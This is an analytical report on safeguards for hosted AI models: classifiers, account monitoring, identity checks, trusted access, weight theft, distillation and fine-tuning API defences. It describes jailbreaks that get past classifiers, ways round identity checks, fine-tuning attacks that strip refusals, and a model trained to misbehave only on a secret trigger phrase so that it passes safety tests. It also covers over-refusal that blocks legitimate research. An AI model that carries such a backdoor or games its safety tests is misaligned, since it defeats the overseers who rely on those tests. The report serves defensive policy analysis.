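The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) describes an automated attack that got past both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban, so monitoring can stop an attack that classifiers alone cannot. The institute advised looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of relying on checks of one exchange at a time.

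A usage policy defines what users can be banned for. Classifier designers use it to decide what to look for, and reviewers use it as grounds for acting on what they find, but the policy doesn't stop anyone by itself. Anthropic calls its Usage Policy the foundation of its safeguards work and lists penalties from warnings and strikes to suspensions and bans. For example, its consumer terms require users to be at least 18. When an account shows signs of belonging to someone younger, the company disables it and offers an age check through an outside firm before restoring it.

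A provider's policy also applies to people it never deals with directly. For example, organisations that build products for minors on Anthropic's models must follow additional guidelines. The provider's own detection may not extend as far. Anthropic scans for child sexual abuse images on its own services, while the partners that also sell access to its models run their own screening. Anyone judging a hosted release should therefore ask which safeguards run on each channel that sells access.

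A single flag is weak grounds for a ban. Suppose one request in a million is a serious attempt at misuse, and the classifier stops one request in 2,000, the rate in Cunningham and colleagues' trial. Even if it catches every serious attempt, 499 of every 500 requests it stops are harmless. Repeated flags on one account are stronger evidence, but a working virologist may trigger them too, so someone has to review the requests. Anthropic also has investigators who search for abuse spread across several accounts and compare it with outside information about known threats.

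Providers can also respond to suspicion without a ban, which avoids cutting off someone who may be innocent. According to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, the company handles accounts that it assesses as higher-risk more conservatively, and it has trained the model to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high-risk. How much a full ban hinders the group depends on how easily it can open another account, which depends on the identity checks.

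### What trained values add

A model that is generally unwilling to help with serious harm can decline harmful requests of a kind nobody anticipated. Classifiers do this badly because they look for the categories on their designers' list. The UK institute found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biological misuse, partly because some monitoring models cover only one kind of harm.

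The other is to handle cases where a filter would block an honest user. A classifier that stops an answer stops all of it. The model can give a nurse the dose at which a drug becomes dangerous and the signs of an overdose, and still decline if the conversation turns to poisoning a patient unnoticed. (Anthropic also uses the word "constitution" for its description of the values it wants Claude to have, which is a separate document from the classifiers' list.)

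The published numbers mostly measure how reliably models refuse requests already known to be harmful, and this has improved. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The case for relying on a model's values in unforeseen situations rests more on reasoning than on these tests. In domains that developers guard with classifiers, refusals are still the weaker layer. The UK institute noted in February 2026 that jailbreaks of the model itself were much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers.

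Making those values *durable*, so that they survive fine-tuning, adds almost nothing to this when only the developer can train the model. The developer's own later training could weaken the values, for example while turning the model into a coding assistant, but the developer can test for that before release and train again.

### Stolen weights

The exception is theft, which leaves only the weight-level safeguards in place, and ordinary refusals are easy to remove. Durable values in a closed model therefore help only if the weights get out and the person holding the copy lacks the resources to undo those values.

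The potential harm from model theft is growing. In its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the same model without the public version's safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. These actors are also the most likely to be able to steal the model.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much the insurance might help. In the earlier example, the group had a 0.002 chance of success through the hosted service. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the weights leak and reach the group, and that the group would succeed half the time with an ordinary copy. The leak adds 0.005 to the group's chance of success, more than twice the risk from the hosted service. If the model's values cut the group's chance with a leaked copy from 0.5 to 0.1, the leak would add only 0.001. Halving the chance of a leak instead would reduce the added risk to 0.0025.

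With current methods, the money is better spent on preventing theft of the weights than on durable safeguards. On these numbers durability looks like better value, but only if it works, and all six published defences in Zloczower and colleagues' experiments failed under longer fine-tuning. A state that steals a model can also pay for more training than the group could.

Developers describe how they try to protect their weights. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its models, checks each user's permission individually and uses multifactor authentication. It gives outside evaluators access through an API instead of handing them the weights. OpenAI isolates Astra and similar models more strictly than before and encrypts their checkpoints, the saved copies of the weights. These controls are sensible, but listing them doesn't show how long a skilled intruder or a dishonest employee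 would need to defeat them. The lack of a publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025 doesn't show this either, because a careful thief would keep the theft secret.

### Blocked work, privacy and dependence

The most visible drawback of hosted safeguards is that they block some legitimate biology and security work. Even when only 0.05% of all traffic is refused, the rate can be much higher in these fields because refusals are not spread evenly. If 0.5% of all requests concerned advanced biology and all the refusals were among them, one in ten advanced biology requests would be refused. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier did.

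Some of this is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers with a "safety margin", so only requests that look very clearly safe get through, and this margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%. When the cyber classifiers trigger, Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5, which disrupts the user less than a refusal would. OpenAI made a similar tradeoff with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but OpenAI acknowledged that they can create friction for benign users.

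Providers can reduce the amount of legitimate work their safeguards block by giving vetted users less restricted access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos lacks Fable's strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Fable's safeguards can still block legitimate work by researchers who aren't approved or never apply.

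Monitoring also reduces everyone's privacy somewhat. A probe or classifier can check an exchange as it happens without storing it, but later review requires stored conversations, which investigators can request through legal process. If a provider promises some customers that it won't store their conversations, it loses later review, its best means of detecting gradual, step-by-step misuse. Such promises are therefore safest for customers the provider already knows well.

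Users of a hosted model depend on the provider's judgement about safeguards. They can't adjust the safety margin, and they can lose access to the model, as users of Fable 5 did when it was suspended in June 2026. The public depends on the provider too, because a company that skimps on safeguards endangers people who have never used its product.

### Repair after release

Developers can improve hosted safeguards while a model is in use. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that when Fable 5 returned at the start of July 2026, it had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak behind its suspension "in over 99% of cases". After the UK institute shared its automated attack with Anthropic and OpenAI, both companies developed measures against it before the institute published. Updates can also make safeguards less disruptive for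 honest users. Like Fable 5, Fable 5.1 has a wide safety margin, but its safeguards block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

Repairs can be uneven. The number of universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI's experts found for biology fell from ten in Grok 4.3 to none in Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four subject areas stayed about the same or rose. A provider can repair only the weaknesses it knows about, so bounty programmes and outside testing matter even after a strong result.

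A provider with a 99% block rate also needs the other stages, because someone who keeps trying will eventually get through. If attempts are independent, that person would trigger 99 blocks on average before the first success, and a provider that watches its logs should have closed the account long before then.

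## Identity checks and trusted access

Closing an account achieves little if its owner can open another minutes later. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks make that harder. The provider asks for a passport or similar document, sometimes with a live photo of the holder's face, and ties the account to that person. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block anyone who tries to verify more.

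People who have shown a passport may behave more carefully, because the provider could tell the police who sent a harmful request. Trusted access also depends on knowing who the trusted users are.

### Why a check needs monitoring behind it

An identity check makes a banned account harder to replace, so its value depends on how many accounts the provider bans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group seeking help with a pathogen needs 300 blocked attempts to find a working jailbreak, and that the provider closes an account after 20. The group then loses 15 accounts. If each replacement takes ten minutes to set up, the bans delay the group by two and a half hours. If each replacement needs another person's identity document and takes two days to arrange, the bans delay it by 30 days, more than twice Clymer and colleagues' two-week minimum for a misuse attempt. But if nobody acts on the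 blocked attempts, the group never loses an account and has to pass the check only once, which one member can do with a real passport.

A valid passport is also weak evidence that a user has good intentions. In the application form for its cybersecurity programme, OpenAI acknowledges that asking for identification and details of professional use won't prevent all misuse, and it also relies on its other safeguards.

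Those safeguards work best when the provider can see what customers do. Anthropic requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, and admits that it loses some goodwill by doing so. OpenAI warns that it may limit use of its more permissive models by customers whose data it doesn't store, or who use the models through another company's platform.

### OpenAI's checks

| Scheme | Who goes through it | What they provide | What they can get |
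|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Customers who want certain products, features or models | Government photo ID, business records or both | Eligibility for those products, features or models |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, for individuals | Security professionals who apply | Proof of identity, a paid plan and a hardware security key | Fewer refusals on defensive security work |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Security teams that apply for the higher tier | Information for a stricter review | Specialised cybersecurity models |
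| Anthropic identity verification | Claude users whom Anthropic prompts | Government photo ID, perhaps a selfie, and business details for organisations | Use of the capability that led to the prompt |

heise online's *AI access only with verification* reported that OpenAI introduced organisation verification after a small number of developers had broken its terms. The requirement applied to upcoming models and left access to existing ones unchanged, so customers who fail the check today can keep using the models they already have.

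Trusted Access for Cyber goes further by loosening safeguards for people who pass its checks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code. The request might come from the code's owner or from someone planning a break-in, and the wording may be identical. Refusals and classifiers use only the conversation, so they hinder honest security work. Knowing who is asking gives the provider evidence that the text doesn't contain. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the approach as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

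OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published in April, announced an expansion of the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also offered users in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned to refuse less and to help analyse software without its source code. According to The Stack, OpenAI divided access in August into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, whose members can also test whether an attack would succeed.

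OpenAI sets stricter access requirements for its stronger models. Approved Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the flagship Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a Red organisation needs separate approval and must connect from an approved network address.

Individual members also need a hardware security key, a small sign-in device whose secret nobody can copy. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, reported a deadline of 1 September 2026, which OpenAI later gave as 1 October. A stolen password is useless without the key, but members can still sign in themselves and pass on other people's requests. OpenAI's terms forbid this, and the company would have to detect it through monitoring.

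Vetting can also go wrong on the provider's side. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed Blue access from the affected accounts and told their owners to apply again.

### How good the vetting has to be

A trusted-access programme opens another route for impostors. In the earlier worked example, the group's chance of success under chat-only access was 0.002. Suppose the provider now offers vetted biologists a version on which the chances of getting past the refusals and the classifier are both 0.5, while the chance of finishing before a ban is still 0.4. An impostor with an approved account then has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 chance of success, which is 50 times as high. The new route becomes the group's best one if the group's chance of getting approved is above 0.02, so the vetting has to stop at least 98 of every 100 impostors to avoid raising the group's chance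 of success.

Without monitoring of approved accounts, the impostor's chance rises to 0.25, and vetting has to stop more than 99 of every 100 impostors. Vetting and monitoring can partly make up for each other, so a provider that watches trusted customers less closely than ordinary ones must be much surer of who they are. The same reasoning applies if the developer puts hazardous knowledge in a removable module and switches it on only for vetted users.

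### Anthropic's checks

Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, writes that Anthropic's identity checks began in April 2026 and calls Claude the first major consumer AI platform to check identity this thoroughly. Users show a physical government document and may have to take a live selfie, which goes to Persona, an outside verification company. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks for this in "a few use cases", such as when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during routine account checks.

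Most users never see the prompt, including some of the people Anthropic wants to keep out. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but Qian used it from there through a connection in Singapore without triggering the check.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic an order that required it to know its users' nationality. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

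The government feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Some reports claimed that Fable 5 had returned around 18 June with compulsory identity and nationality checks. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026) found nothing to support these claims, and both models were still off on 22 June. Anthropic said the directive restricted access by nationality but did not mention any required method of checking nationality.

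Anthropic's existing checks would probably not have been enough to comply with the order. They covered only some users, and they accept driving licences, which prove identity but usually not citizenship. Many people also use Claude through another company's product, and Anthropic may never deal with them directly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note on the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

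The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to what its letter called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls, and access returned the next day. The company promised to let federal authorities test new models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Bove does not mention nationality checks among these commitments.

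### Copying a model through fake accounts

Identity checks are also supposed to stop people from opening accounts in bulk, a tactic useful for copying a model. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. The strong model can also grade the weaker one's attempts, and the developer can train on those grades. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

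A copy trained on another model's answers usually lacks the original's safeguards. Classifiers and monitoring run on the provider's servers, so the copy doesn't inherit them. It may learn to refuse harmful requests if its training examples include refusals, but whoever assembles the examples can leave those out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that if a lab publishes such a copy's weights, the capabilities spread beyond any government's control.

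In that February post, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter.

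A larger campaign became public in June. In *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Freifeld (2026) reported on a letter to two US senators in which Anthropic accused the Chinese company of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Quartz (2026) reported that about 25,000 fraudulent accounts were involved. Anthropic also warned in the letter that such copying would help Chinese companies reach advanced cyber capabilities sooner.

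These numbers average out to about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so a limit on each account's use would have caught little unless a few accounts sent most of the exchanges. In the earlier cases, Anthropic found that the pattern across accounts gives such campaigns away. A prompt that looks harmless alone becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of versions of it.

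The Alibaba campaign began in the same month as Anthropic's identity checks, which applied to only some users. This shows that selective checking left room for a very large operation, but not that the checks fail when someone faces them.

The February campaigns targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. These capabilities make a copied model better at cyberattacks but give it little knowledge of pathogens, which Claude's classifiers would try to block no matter who asked. The copying is therefore a less direct danger in biology than in cybersecurity.

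### How people get around the checks

Most people who get around Anthropic's controls aren't AI companies. Qian describes a market in China for "transfer stations", which are servers abroad that forward customers' requests to Claude and send back the answers. Students, professors, programmers and hobbyists use them, often for 70–90% less than the official price. Operators may cover these discounts partly by selling records of the conversations as training data, although Qian found no firm evidence of how often this happens.

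Specialists supply the operators with foreign phone numbers, payment cards and accounts. AI tools can forge identity documents and imitate a face on camera. Qian reports, based on informal conversations and desk research, that when forgery fails, agents travel to poorer countries in Africa or Latin America and recruit real people to pass the check. If Anthropic bans an account, the operator replaces it, sometimes within hours. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

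A transfer station also weakens the monitoring that identity checks rely on. The provider sees the operator's address instead of the customer's, and one account may mix many customers' requests. Even a correct ban penalizes the wrong person, because the account is verified in the name of someone who has never used Claude. A harmful task is even harder to reconstruct when it is split into small steps across several accounts.

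Black-market prices give a rough idea of how much protection is left. Qian cites an earlier black market for Worldcoin, which registers people by scanning their eyes, where an iris scan sold for under $30. At $30 per identity, the group that lost 15 accounts would pay $450 for replacements, out of a budget of up to $30,000. A company that needed 25,000 identities would pay $750,000. A verified Claude account may well cost more than an iris scan, since it needs a document and sometimes a live selfie. But the comparison suggests the checks are a much bigger expense for someone copying a model than for a small group that needs a few accounts.

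The group may not get the model it pays for in this market, because operators sometimes send requests to a cheaper model and label the answers as coming from the expensive one. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center, in which a supposed Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the real one.

In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, expects the market to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban. Uren treats the June suspension as the exception because it would probably have stopped the copying, but only by stopping everyone's access. Uren's prediction seems right for well-funded buyers who can wait. It is less clear for the small group, which has to find a trustworthy seller, can't easily tell which model it is using, and leaves its requests on a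 stranger's server.

The threat of being identified has also done little to deter the AI companies. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers without needing to check passports, and published the company's name. Two months later the Alibaba campaign began. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API doesn't count as exporting it. Uren notes that the US government also held off putting more than 100 Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Identification deters people only if somebody is willing and able to punish them, so it probably has a stronger effect on people in countries whose police cooperate with police in the provider's country.

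### Objections

Identity checks require people to give sensitive documents to a company they may never have heard of. Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID and selfie images, that contracts limit how Persona can use them, and that Anthropic won't train models on them. Anthropic can still look at the records, for example to review an appeal, and must hand them over if it receives a valid legal demand. Checking only users who trigger a warning or want a sensitive capability puts less data at risk, but it leaves the gaps that transfer stations use.

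None of these promises protect the people whom recruiters pay to pass identity checks for others. Qian points out that fraudsters can reuse these people's faces and documents to open bank accounts, and that these people may face the legal consequences.

Another objection is that the rules exclude people because of where they live or come from. OpenAI accepts identity documents only from supported countries, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also barred companies that are more than half owned by firms based in countries it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever they operate. Anthropic cites national security for its restrictions on China, while OpenAI notes that people who can't join Daybreak can still use ChatGPT. But a hospital in an excluded country faces the same hackers as one elsewhere and gets less help against them. A determined attacker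 there can use a transfer station, so much of the burden falls on people who obey the rules.

Trusted access also gives a few companies power over who can do certain kinds of work. OpenAI can suspend a member at its sole discretion, and its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the decision. The company says it doesn't want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", so it uses clear, objective criteria such as identity checks and aims to automate them. This is a fair answer for the basic tier. For higher access, though, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem among the factors, which is a matter of judgement. Published reasons for refusals and an independent appeal would address more of this concern.

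Governments can hold the same power, as the June order showed. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent and fair process set out in law. Such a process would also protect users, hundreds of millions of whom lost a model overnight.

### Where identity checks stop working

Nobody can check the identity of people who run a downloaded model. Even if a developer requires a passport check before download, one approved person can share the file, and the developer has no accounts to ban afterwards. A transfer station needs a steady supply of accounts, while someone with the weights needs only a computer powerful enough to run them.

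When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, it expected open-weight models with strong cyber capabilities to become widely available soon, and it wanted its own tools to reach defenders first. On that reasoning, trusted access gives defenders a head start that lasts until an open-weight model catches up. At the current gap, the head start is only several months, and successful distillation would shorten it.

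## Fine-tuning APIs: screening the data, limiting the training, testing the result

To fine-tune a model through an API, a customer needs only a small file of example conversations. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Training takes minutes or hours. The provider can intervene at six points in this process.

| Control point | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
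|---|---|---|
| Vetting the customer | People who won't identify themselves, or whom the provider has already banned | Verified customers with bad intentions, and honest ones who weaken a model by accident |
| Screening the training data | Openly harmful examples | Data that does harm only in combination |
| Constraining the training | Some loss of refusals, even when no single example is at fault | Longer or more aggressive training than the method can withstand |
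| Testing the tuned model | Models that openly comply with harmful requests | Models that misbehave only on prompts the testers didn't think of |
| Filtering the answers | Harmful text from a model that no longer refuses | Answers that look harmless on their own |
| Keeping logs | Repeated attempts, and patterns across jobs and accounts | Anything nobody reviews |

### What a little training does to refusals

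Concern about these services goes back to 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's API to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful question-and-answer pairs for less than $0.20. The share of harmful requests that drew an answer with the worst possible harmfulness score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, said the training broadly removed the guardrails and exposed behaviour that was already there.

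Qi and colleagues ran another experiment that matters more for honest customers. They trained the same model on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The same data raised the rate from 0.3% to 16.1% on Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta.

Those models are now old, and providers have added checks since, but researchers keep finding the effect. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on school-level maths problems substantially weakened the safety of two small open-weight models, though less than harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning speech-processing models on harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers deliberately selected those recordings, so an ordinary customer would be unlikely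 to do that much damage.

Training on harmless data doesn't always weaken a model's safeguards. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same set of maths problems with a low learning rate, which means that each training step changed the weights only a little. The model then gave harmful answers to only 2.05% of harmful prompts. Qi and colleagues had found that higher learning rates and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage. A provider therefore can't tell from the data alone whether a harmless job will weaken the model's safeguards.

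*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews some explanations for why refusals are so fragile, including findings that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the weights. In the audio experiments, the tuned models could still detect harmful requests but had stopped refusing them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that training on harmless data disrupts the mechanism that routes a request to a refusal, and that this explains why refusals can be recovered afterwards. If so, a provider may be able to repair a tuned model without repeating its whole safety training.

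### Screening the data

Vetting, the first control point, makes it harder to return after a ban but doesn't prevent accidental damage. The next control point is the training file. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the check finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer gets a message naming the categories and isn't charged. Customers can't change the thresholds. None of the four categories is specific to biology, so a provider worried about the group seeking help with a pathogen would also want a dedicated classifier.

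A good screener works well against openly harmful data. In 2023, OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17 of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful questions and 21 of the 100 answers. But when they gave GPT-4 the usage policy and a scoring guide, it gave all 100 examples the worst score. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, also concludes that layered checks can detect explicitly harmful data. Screening therefore blocks the cheapest attack, which cost $0.20.

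Screening is much weaker against data that isn't openly harmful. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no harmful content, and none of the screening tools they tried, including GPT-4, flagged them. Training on these examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%.

A model learns from what the examples have in common, while the screener judges each one separately. A company might upload a thousand customer-service conversations in which the assistant always does what the customer asks. Each conversation is fine on its own, but none shows the assistant declining a request. A stricter filter wouldn't solve this, because it would have to reject the files of many honest customers. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) concludes that defences which look for individual harmful training examples or answers are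 fundamentally limited in their ability to prevent fine-tuning attacks.

Some services also offer reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a way of grading the model's answers instead of supplying correct answers. The provider has to examine the grading instructions too, because the training data may contain no answers to screen.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that when a provider finds that a tuned model has become less safe, it may not know which examples caused the damage or how the model changed. This is a reason to protect the model before or during training instead of relying on repairing it afterward.

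### Constraining the training

A simple protection is to mix refusals into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals to their 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate after training fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 250, 500 or 1,000 refusals to the Alpaca data lowered the rate from 31.8% to between 19.7% and 22.1%, still about four times the original model's 5.5%. Going from 250 refusals to 1,000 made almost no difference.

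Antibody, the method that Nguyen and colleagues developed, instead reduces how much the model learns from suspicious examples. Before the service opens, the provider trains the model so that small changes to its weights make little difference to how readily it produces harmful answers. During the customer's job, the method compares how likely the current model is to give the customer's answer with how likely it is to refuse. For a prompt x with the customer's answer y, the score is

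r = log(probability of y given x ÷ probability of a refusal given x)

Training handles examples in batches, and each example's weight in its batch is

w = exp(r/τ) ÷ (the sum of exp(r/τ) over the whole batch)

where τ sets how sharply the weights differ. If τ is 1 and a harmless example scores 4 points higher than a harmful one, the harmless example gets about 55 times the weight. The method thus relies on the model's own safety training to identify bad data, and nobody has to label or delete anything.

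Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody on customer data for four tasks, with harmful examples mixed in. The tuned models gave harmful answers to 7.04% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 33.57% after ordinary training and 15.29% with the next best method. Antibody had little effect on how well the models learned the customer's task. Its rate of harmful answers was below 1.5% on three narrow tasks, such as sorting news articles, but 24.18% on general instruction-following, compared with 11.44% for a competing method called Lisa. Qi and colleagues found that training on general instruction-following can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless.

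The formula suggests two weaknesses. The weights in a batch always add up to one, so if every example is harmful, the model still learns from all of them. Nguyen and colleagues tested proportions of harmful data only up to 25%, and a malicious customer could use more. The score also depends on the model's tendency to refuse, so harmful data that looks harmless will tend to get a normal weight.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) addresses the first weakness. Its method, SafeHold, adds the provider's own safety examples and a refusal target to the training objective. SafeHold doesn't have to identify harmful examples, so it can also handle files that contain only harmful ones. RefusalGuard constrains training to preserve the internal features behind refusals. In the maths experiment, it preserved safety much better than ordinary training, and the model still performed competitively on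 the maths.

### Does a training limit make weak protection useful?

Antibody reweights the customer's data during the job, so the provider must control the training. That control might also make modest tamper resistance more useful for a fine-tuning API than for open weights. In Zloczower and colleagues' experiments, the published defences mostly delayed the return of harmful behaviour. Someone who has downloaded the weights can overcome the delay by training for longer, but a provider can end the job first. For example, a defence that holds for 500 training steps would be enough if the provider stopped at 400.

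This is an inference, because none of these experiments tests a provider's limit against an attacker trying to get around it, but some results support it. Antibody kept the harmful rate below 10% even when Nguyen and colleagues increased training from 10 passes over the data to 100. *Safety Anchor* (2026), which also assumes a hosted service, reports that some earlier defences failed by the fifth pass while its own method held for 50. Nguyen and colleagues also added Antibody's parts one at a time on the maths task. The harmful rate was 23.94% with ordinary training, 13.02% with the main protection built in beforehand, and 4.44% when they also reweighted the data. An addition to the earlier safety training cut it to 1.24%. A developer who publishes the weights can use the protection built in beforehand, but can't make anyone reweight the data.

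The main argument against the inference is that harmful training can be very short. Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack on Llama-2 took five training steps. An ordinary job in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, with 1,000 examples in batches of 16 and 20 passes over the data, takes 1,250. A limit that allows this job would also allow an attacker 250 times as many steps as Qi and colleagues used on a model with no defence. A defence would have to hold for more than a thousand steps, but in the independent tests that Hossain and colleagues cite, the best ones held for several hundred.

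Smaller jobs fit more easily within a limit on training steps. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 examples, and ten passes over them would take about 32 steps at the same batch size. A provider could therefore set a low limit for new customers and raise it for those it has vetted.

The provider also has to limit the learning rate and the total training across jobs, as well as the number of steps. Zloczower and colleagues found that at the highest learning rate they tried, all six defended versions of one Llama model ended up almost as harmful as the undefended version. Antibody's harmful rate also started to rise sharply at ten times its usual learning rate. OpenAI lets customers start a new job from a model they have already tuned, so a limit on each job does little unless the provider counts all the training since the original model.

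Even with a perfect limit, the group could go back to prompting the ordinary hosted model, where its chance of success was 0.002 in the earlier worked example.

Modest tamper resistance is probably more useful for fine-tuning APIs than for open weights, but it mainly helps honest customers. They don't adapt their data to defeat the defence or try again with a new account, and data screening can't help them because their data contains nothing harmful. Against deliberate misuse, the other controls matter more.

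### Testing the tuned model

After training, the provider can test the model's answers before the customer gets to use it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists test categories such as self-harm instructions and advice on committing illicit acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft runs a similar test by simulating conversations with the tuned model.

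These tests can catch accidental damage that data screening misses, because they measure the model's behavior. They also produce errors that waste customers' time. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model trained on data about planning steps for data analysis failed the safety tests, although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. According to the reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again.

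An attacker can train a model to pass a safety test and still misbehave. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a prompt contained a secret phrase. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of the test prompts without the phrase, close to the original model's 1.8%, and to 63.3% with it. A fixed list of test prompts is unlikely to include the phrase.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, that audits fine-tuning jobs. The agent can read the training data, question the model before and after tuning, run a standard set of 330 harmful prompts and adapt those prompts to anything suspicious in the data. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it on eight kinds of attack and five harmless jobs, auditing each one 20 times with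 every set of tools. All the attacks had already got past OpenAI's checks.

| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected, at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Standard harmful prompts | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| The same, with ten audits and a lead auditor to review them | 50.7% |
| Training data, questions and harmful prompts adapted to the data | 47.7% |
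| All tools, single auditor | 56.2% |

The biggest gains came from letting the auditor adapt its test prompts and from pooling several audits. Adding tools didn't always help, because the tools also made the auditor more suspicious of harmless jobs. Some of those suspicions were fair. One model tuned on harmless Kashmiri text had begun to answer some harmful requests, though not very helpfully.

In the worked example, the group's chance of success through fine-tuning was 0.0048. An auditor that misses 43.8% of attacks would cut this to about 0.0021, almost the same as the group's chance through plain prompting. This miss rate applies directly here because Egler and colleagues measured it on attacks that had already passed the data check. So even a mediocre auditor would remove nearly all the extra risk that fine-tuning adds for this group, and a much better one would hardly lower the risk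 further.

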